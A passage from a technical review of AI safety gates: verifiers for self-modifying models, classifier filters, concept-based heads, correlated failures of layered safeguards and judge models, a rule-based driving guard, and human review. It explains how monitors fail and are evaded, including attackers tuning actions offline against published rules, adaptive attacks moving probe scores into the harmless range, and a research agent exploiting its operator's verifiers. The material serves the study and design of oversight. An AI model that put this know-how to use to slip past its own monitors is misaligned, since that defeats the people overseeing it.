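The companion preprint tests the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 added weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes sampled inside the region were safe, and the preprint reports that the verifier accepted 35.2% of safe changes.

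The absence of unsafe acceptances depends on the value of L, which nobody proved. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a precaution. If perplexity rises faster in some other direction, the region may contain unsafe changes that the samples missed. Fifty successes are consistent with up to about 6% of the changes in the region being unsafe. They are also weak evidence for the estimate of L, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53 when the estimate would have allowed 97.

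The 35.2% figure depends on how many changes Scrivens sampled inside and outside the region. It matches 50 accepted changes out of 142 safe ones, with the other 92 outside. Sampling 100 changes inside instead of 50 would have raised the figure to about 52% with the same verifier.

An estimated L can fail. Scrivens ran the procedure with five random seeds on a simulated robot arm with obstacles, and one run accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates L analytically and calls the guarantee unconditional, though it covers only the chosen scenarios.

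### The test of 18 classifiers

Scrivens reports that all 18 classifier configurations failed to meet the two demands. Fifteen combined standard methods, such as random forests and neural networks, with different descriptions of each change. The other three were gates designed for the robot controller. One of these, a small network that was trained once, accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones over 500 steps. The other two accepted unsafe changes more often than safe ones.

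These results do not test the theorem, because most of the classifiers kept a fixed threshold and were certain to fail. Any constant error rate made their total risk grow without limit. A proper test would have tightened the threshold on a schedule and measured how many safe changes still passed. On artificial data with the safe and unsafe groups two standard deviations apart, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, but Scrivens counted it as a failure because its total risk would also grow without limit.

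The classifiers also had little signal for telling safe changes from unsafe ones. In three simulated robot tasks, the two groups were only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations apart. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to a ROC AUC of 0.52 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The comparison with the verifier was also uneven. The verifier's best result, 500 safe changes accepted out of 500, came from changes about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. A gate that accepted everything would have matched that result. For changes as large as those in the classifier tests, the verifier accepts fewer than one in a million.

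### Limited runs and tolerable risk

No real system makes infinitely many changes. For N proposals and a total miss budget B, Scrivens gives the largest expected number of safe acceptances as N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s), where s is the distance between the groups in standard deviations and every proposal is safe. With B = 1, the gate would accept one unsafe change on average if every proposal were unsafe. The results depend heavily on how well the classifier separates the groups:

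| Separation s | ROC AUC | Safe changes accepted out of 1,000 | Safe changes accepted out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 18 | 87 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 138 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 464 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 818 | 226,000 |

A good classifier can therefore be useful for a long time if the operator tolerates a small total risk. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) guarantees a limit on this risk for agents that use tools. It uses conformal risk control to hold the miss rate per action at δ/H, which keeps the chance of an unsafe episode over H actions below δ. For a 1% limit over 1,000 actions, the miss rate must be 0.001%, which requires at least 99,999 examples of violations. The future actions must also be exchangeable with those examples.

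### Who defines the safe region

A verifier can guarantee only the property its developers specify. Low perplexity does not stop GPT-2 from producing harmful text. Scrivens also applied the verifier while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, with ten adversarial prompts as the full safety check. The model passed all 42 checks. In a second run with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and did not meet the safety standard at the end. Scrivens presents the results as evidence that the method works with any safety check, but they also suggest that the ten-prompt check was too weak.

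A self-modifying agent may exploit such weaknesses. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that runs in isolation and cannot edit its own grading code. Even so, two of the verifiers its operator wrote were exploitable for a full iteration.

Verification also has a theoretical limit, because no finite set of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Certifying this program as safe would prove the conjecture. The limit does not apply to Scrivens's verifier, which has to approve only some safe changes.

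Both of Scrivens's papers are single-author preprints, and there seems to be no independent replication or direct published response. Wu and colleagues' result supports the idea that fixed evidence and a finite error budget can stop progress, but it is not a check of Scrivens's proof or experiments.

### What carries over to content filtering

A content filter with a constant miss rate also makes more mistakes in total the longer it runs. The gate in the earlier base-rate example misses five harmful exchanges per million exchanges handled, so on a service that handles a million a day, it would miss 1,825 a year. To keep the total finite over unlimited use, the filter would have to keep getting stricter, and it would eventually block nearly all harmless requests if the scores overlap as in the theorem.

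Few operators need the total number of misses to stay finite over unlimited time. They can set a tolerable number of misses per day or year and keep the threshold fixed. A missed request can cause serious harm, but it does not normally alter the model or the filter, so it does not make later decisions less safe. The argument applies more closely to an agent whose approved actions change its own code, memory or permissions.

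The theorem assumes that proposals come from given distributions, so it also does not cover attackers who search for inputs that a particular filter misses.

The proposed alternative is harder to apply to content filters. Scrivens's region contains small changes to a model's parameters, while a content filter judges texts, and a small change to a text can make a harmless request harmful. A content verifier would need a region of texts that someone could prove harmless. Operators can define such a region for narrow cases, such as a menu of approved replies, but not for open-ended conversation.

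## What a structured head gains and costs in the whole gate

A structured head can be readable, easy to edit and provably monotone, but its only inputs are the numbers the encoder produces. If an attacker can change those numbers, the head applies its rules to false information.

### What no head can recover

Let E be the encoder and h the head, so that h(E(x)) is the logit for an input x. Suppose the encoder gives a harmful input x and a harmless input x′ the same representation. Then

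E(x) = E(x′), and therefore h(E(x)) = h(E(x′))

Both inputs get the same score, so any threshold blocks both or lets both through. This is the main objection to relying on a structured head for robustness, and it also applies to an ordinary linear head.

Exact matches are rare because a representation contains many decimal numbers, but near matches cause almost the same problem. Let L_E be the largest factor by which the encoder can magnify the distance between two inputs, and let L_h be the same factor for the head. Then

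|h(E(x)) − h(E(x′))| ≤ L_h × L_E × ‖x − x′‖

If L_E is 200 and L_h is 2, changing an image by a distance of 0.01 can move the logit by up to 4. A head with an L_h of 1 would halve that limit. But a developer could achieve this by halving every weight and the constant, which would also halve the logits of ordinary inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, no verdict would change, with or without an attack. A structured head therefore adds robustness only if it reduces an attack's effect on the logit more than it reduces the difference between the logits of harmful and harmless inputs.

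Structure can also create new matches, for example when a head rounds concept scores to yes or no.

By the same inequality, an attacker who wants to move the concept scores by a given distance must change the input by at least that distance divided by L_E. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, concludes from this that protecting the concept layer also protects the input. The protection may be tiny, however, because with an L_E of 200, an input change of 0.0025 could be enough to lower a concept score from 0.9 to 0.4.

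Sridhar also presents a training method for a bird classifier that raises the change in concept scores that an attack needs from 0.46 to more than 4,200. The classifier has 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the larger figure held for every image, no change in the scores could alter a verdict, and the head would have to give the same species for every bird. So the figure can't be a realistic measure of resistance to attack.

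### Attacks on concept scores

Researchers have known for several years that attackers can manipulate named concepts. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes small changes to images that erase a concept from a model's predictions or introduce a false one. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that concept bottlenecks are at least harder to manipulate than networks that compare images with learned prototypes, because the bottlenecks learn their concepts from human labels.

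A concept layer does not reliably make a classifier more or less robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary image classifier with a concept-based one built on the same type of network, using an image generator to change pictures gradually or switch individual concepts on and off. On pictures of birds, the concept-based classifier changed its answer more often at every strength of change, but after correction for multiple tests, the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were switched. On a second dataset, with ten broad classes such as animals and vehicles, neither classifier changed its answer much. The paper concludes that a concept layer changes where a classifier is sensitive, depending on how similar the classes are and which concepts the model uses.

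Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, proved the encoder objection as a theorem. In their classifier, a neural network recognises attributes, such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit derives the class from them. They measure changes by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If an attack shifts the attribute probabilities by 0.3 on this measure, it can shift the class probabilities by at most 0.3. They conclude that the robustness of the whole classifier depends only on the attribute network.

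That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the damage. Their own experiments show that a better head can reduce the damage. In one dataset, each picture contained five handwritten digits, and the task was to predict their sum. The researchers chose the allowed combinations so that any two with different sums differed in all five digits. If the network misreads two digits, the result is still closer to the correct combination than to any combination with a different sum, so a head that accepts near matches can recover the correct sum. When the attack targeted one digit and changed pixels by up to 0.11, this head was correct more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 40% for the original head with the same attribute network.

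The method works like an error-correcting code and needs the same kind of redundancy. Its advantage shrank when attackers targeted more attributes than the code could correct. On traffic signs, attacking one attribute often made the network misclassify others too. For example, all the diamond-shaped signs in the data were white, so the network may have used shape to recognise colour. Training the attribute network on attacked images reduced this effect, but this was again a change to the neural part. A safety gate would also need similarly redundant concepts, and real requests do not fall into neatly separated combinations of concepts.

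### How a rule combines errors

The rule in the head determines how much each detector's mistakes matter. Suppose a harmful request should trigger three concept detectors, and an attack fools each of them 5% of the time. Each detector also responds to 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others:

| The gate blocks if | Misses if failures are independent | Misses if one change fools all three | False alarms |
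|---|---|---|---|
| All three detectors respond | 14.3% | 5% | 0.0001% |
| At least two respond | 0.7% | 5% | 0.03% |
| Any one responds | 0.0125% | 5% | 3.0% |

A rule that needs all three detectors to flag an attack misses it whenever any one of them does, which happens for 1 − 0.95³ of the attacks. A rule that needs only one detector to flag it misses just 0.05³, provided the detectors miss attacks independently. If the same change fools all three, the gate misses 400 times as many attacks as calculated and still has three times the false alarms of a single detector.

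Most real cases lie between these extremes. For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two miss rates of 5%, independence gives 0.25%. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples this to 0.73%, and a correlation of 0.43 raises it to 2.3%.

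### How often safeguards fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for gates that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that a gate should block. One gate searched each proposed action for text patterns, using 174 rules with one pattern each. The others were language models used as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.4% of the time, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed the same action 1.1% of the time if their failures were independent, but the measured figure was 5.2%.

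Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges were worth about 1.3 layers, while the rules and a judge were worth about 2.1. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. The failures of a DeepSeek model overlapped with those of OpenAI and Anthropic models about as much as the Anthropic models' failures overlapped with each other.

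Models other than safety judges also make correlated errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that when groups of three models answered medical questions, many of their high-risk errors were unanimous, so a majority vote could not correct them.

The good result for rules has limits. Yang's planned statistical test did not show that the rules were independent of any of the judges. The rules and all three main test sets came from the same project, and its developers had used two of the sets to write or repair rules. On 558 risky shell scripts from another team, every gate missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them and also misleads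 the judge.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attacks. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. These included a guard model, two probes on the model's hidden states and a filter for unlikely text. They ran an attack program against each safeguard separately, using 100 harmful requests, and compared which requests succeeded.

The results of two independent runs of the attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answers to than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that, so the experiment gave no evidence that any pair covered each other's weaknesses. However, much of the overlap may come from the requests rather than from a shared flaw in the safeguards.

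One of the probes illustrates the encoder objection. It separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with a ROC AUC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the range of harmless ones. Measurements of single safeguards also underestimated how often all seven together would refuse harmless test requests. The predicted rate was 60%, and the measured rate was 83%.

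Guards with different encoders can sometimes fail on different inputs. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, changes designed to make one image guard flag harmless pictures worked on that guard 76% to 86% of the time, but less than 4% of the time on guards with other image encoders. The attackers optimised each change against a single guard, so optimising against several at once might work better. The concept detectors inside one gate usually share an encoder, so they lack even this protection. Adding a component that uses different information is more promising than adding another concept to the same representation.

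### The dispute over accuracy and upkeep

In the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use readable models when the stakes are high, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. For a safety gate, a readable head lets an auditor compare the rules with the written policy, and lets an operator change the policy without retraining the network. It also makes failures easier to repair. If a gate misses a scam, an engineer can check whether the concept "asks for money" had a low score or whether the rules didn't use that score. The engineer can then fix a low score with new training examples, or edit the rules if they are at fault.

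Fixed rules also give the same verdict for the same input, which makes an audit easier to repeat. Yang's judges were less stable. A judge recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one test round and 76 in another with different instructions and working conditions. In a further round, Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, but another version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a log field recording which model had answered.

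Critics say that readable models are less accurate, and Chen and Zhao write that concept bottlenecks usually perform worse than ordinary deep networks. With unlimited training data, the best head that uses only named concepts can at most match the best head that uses the whole representation. With limited data, a restricted head can do better, because its rules supply knowledge that the network would otherwise have to learn from examples.

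In comparisons that keep the neural part the same, a structured head sometimes improves results and sometimes worsens them. R²-Guard's logic did better than taking the highest score from the same classifiers, while the malware detector MalSets lost some accuracy in exchange for its guarantee against added code. Whether structure reduces accuracy therefore depends on whether it adds useful knowledge or removes useful evidence.

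Comparing whole systems can make other advantages look like benefits of the structured head. GLiGuard checks a text of 1,024 tokens in 73 milliseconds, compared with 486 for Qwen3Guard-8B. GLiGuard's rules contribute little to this speed, which Zaratiana and colleagues attribute to its small encoder and to the fact that it generates no text. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, takes only 85 milliseconds for a short text because it outputs a single word, while the smaller Qwen3Guard-8B takes 426.

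Some of GLiGuard's weaknesses also come from its neural predictions. On chatbot answers from XSTest, its F1 score was 74.3%, compared with 92.1% for Qwen3Guard. Removing the harm-category rule raised the score only to 75.0%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the neural predictions. The time that structure adds ranges from very little in R²-Guard to a great deal in GUARDEN.

Rules also miss harms that nobody thought to list. Yang's rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two test sets that the project had used to write or repair them, but 52.9% in a third set, which covered cloud services, databases and other areas the rules did not target. Although the rules were largely independent of the judges, a rule layer that misses half of the attacks still lets through about half of whatever a judge misses.

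Writing more rules did not necessarily solve this problem. A set of additional cloud rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent for human review as misses. But the new rules blocked nothing that any group of three judges had let through, so they would have added work for an operator without improving the protection of the whole system. The original rules had been much more useful. When Yang summed the results for the four possible groups of three judges, the original rules caught 86 of the actions the groups had missed, and a fourth judge caught 22.

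Publishing rules also helps attackers. They can check an action against a list of patterns on their own computer and revise it until nothing matches, without sending any requests to the gate. Open neural guards have a similar weakness, since attackers can download them and search for errors, but with a list of patterns they don't need to search.

### Rules for a self-driving car

Structured rules work best when the gate controls an action with measurable quantities. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added a rule-based guard to TransFuser v6, a neural network that drives a simulated car. The network uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to choose a steering command and a throttle or brake command. Before the car carries out the commands, the guard compares them with five rules:

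| Rule | What it depends on | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Distance and speed of obstacles on the planned path | Throttle and brake |
| Speed limit | Speed of the car | Throttle and brake |
| Red light | Distance to the stop line | Throttle and brake |
| Pedestrian | Distance and closing speed | Throttle and brake |
| Stable steering | Speed of the car | Steering |

Most of the rules that limit throttle and brake start from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time:

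v_stop = √(2 × a × d)

where a is the braking rate and d the distance available. The guard compares this with the car's current speed v. The highest command it permits is

(v_stop − v) / c

where c is a constant that converts a difference in speed into a command, and the result is limited to the range from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle).

Suppose the car is 20 metres from a red light, travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed is √160, or 12.6 metres per second. If c is 5, the highest permitted throttle command is −0.47. If the network proposes a throttle of 0.3, the guard replaces it with −0.47, the nearest permitted command. The guard doesn't change the steering unless the steering rule applies. If several rules limit the throttle, the guard applies the strictest one.

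The collision rule considers only obstacles near the network's planned path, so the car does not brake for every parked vehicle. It uses radar both combined with camera detections and on its own. Radar can detect a solid object that the camera network does not recognise, such as a wall painted to look like an open road. The guard therefore partly avoids the encoder objection, because the radar measurement does not depend on how the network represents the scene.

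### What the driving guard gained and lost

The researchers tested the system on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of simulated routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair have the same road and type of hazard, but one uses familiar objects and the other unfamiliar ones. The driving score measures progress along the route, with deductions for violations, and the success rate is the share of routes that the car completes cleanly:

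| Routes | Driving score without guard | Driving score with guard | Success rate without guard | Success rate with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90.2 | 86.7 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar | 79.5 | 80.0 | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. Collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and those with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of routes with a minimum-speed violation rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more routes ran out of time. The success rate must give little weight to slow driving, since 81.3% of the unfamiliar routes still counted as successes. An evaluation that penalised delay more would be less favourable to the guard.

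The guard also lowered the success rate on Bench2Drive, a second benchmark with familiar situations, from 99.0% to 94.8%. It can only restrict what the network does, so each unnecessary intervention wastes time. The Fail2Drive figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves, so some of the difference could come from how the tests were run.

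The guard can reject a dangerous command but cannot plan a new route. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, the guard had no good command to choose, so it stopped the car. Its braking limits also depend on accurate distance measurements, and the pedestrian rule does not apply if the sensors miss a pedestrian. The results are from simulation, where sensors and traffic may behave more predictably than on a real road.

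A content filter has no equivalent of the stopping distance, so its rules can only determine what happens after a classifier has judged what a text means.

### Combining networks, rules and people

Many gates combine neural detection with structured decisions, and their error rates depend on how the two are arranged. Suppose a neural judge and a set of rules each miss 5% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless inputs, with independent errors. If either can block an input, together they miss 0.25% of attacks and flag 2% of harmless inputs. If the judge checks only what the rules flag, and the gate blocks only what both flag, they miss 9.75% of attacks but flag just 0.01% of harmless inputs. The second arrangement takes less compute, which is also why some gates use a probe to decide what a larger classifier checks. Its first stage needs a very low threshold to keep misses low.

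In another kind of hybrid, such as GLiGuard and GUARDEN, the rules work on the neural detector's output. This makes the decision readable, but the rules cannot catch an attack that the detector has missed. The driving guard combines both approaches, because its rules use raw radar measurements as well as the network's detections.

Human review can add information that neither the network nor the rules have. But evaluations often count an attack as stopped once it is sent to a person. One of Yang's judges let through 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and sent 47 to review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47, and 9.8% if nobody reviews them and they all go through. If reviewers mistakenly approved a fifth of the 47, it would be about 3.1%. In Yang's study, counting the actions sent to review as stopped instead of missed reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that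 sent the most actions to review.

Reviewers also need to see the original input. If they receive only the concept scores, they can't distinguish two requests with the same scores any better than the head can. Time also limits what reviewers can do. A car cannot wait for a reviewer, so the driving guard's fallback is to brake. An agent that makes payments can use all three parts. Software enforces the spending limit, a neural guard checks whether the payment matches what the user asked for, and a person approves any payment to a new account before the money leaves.
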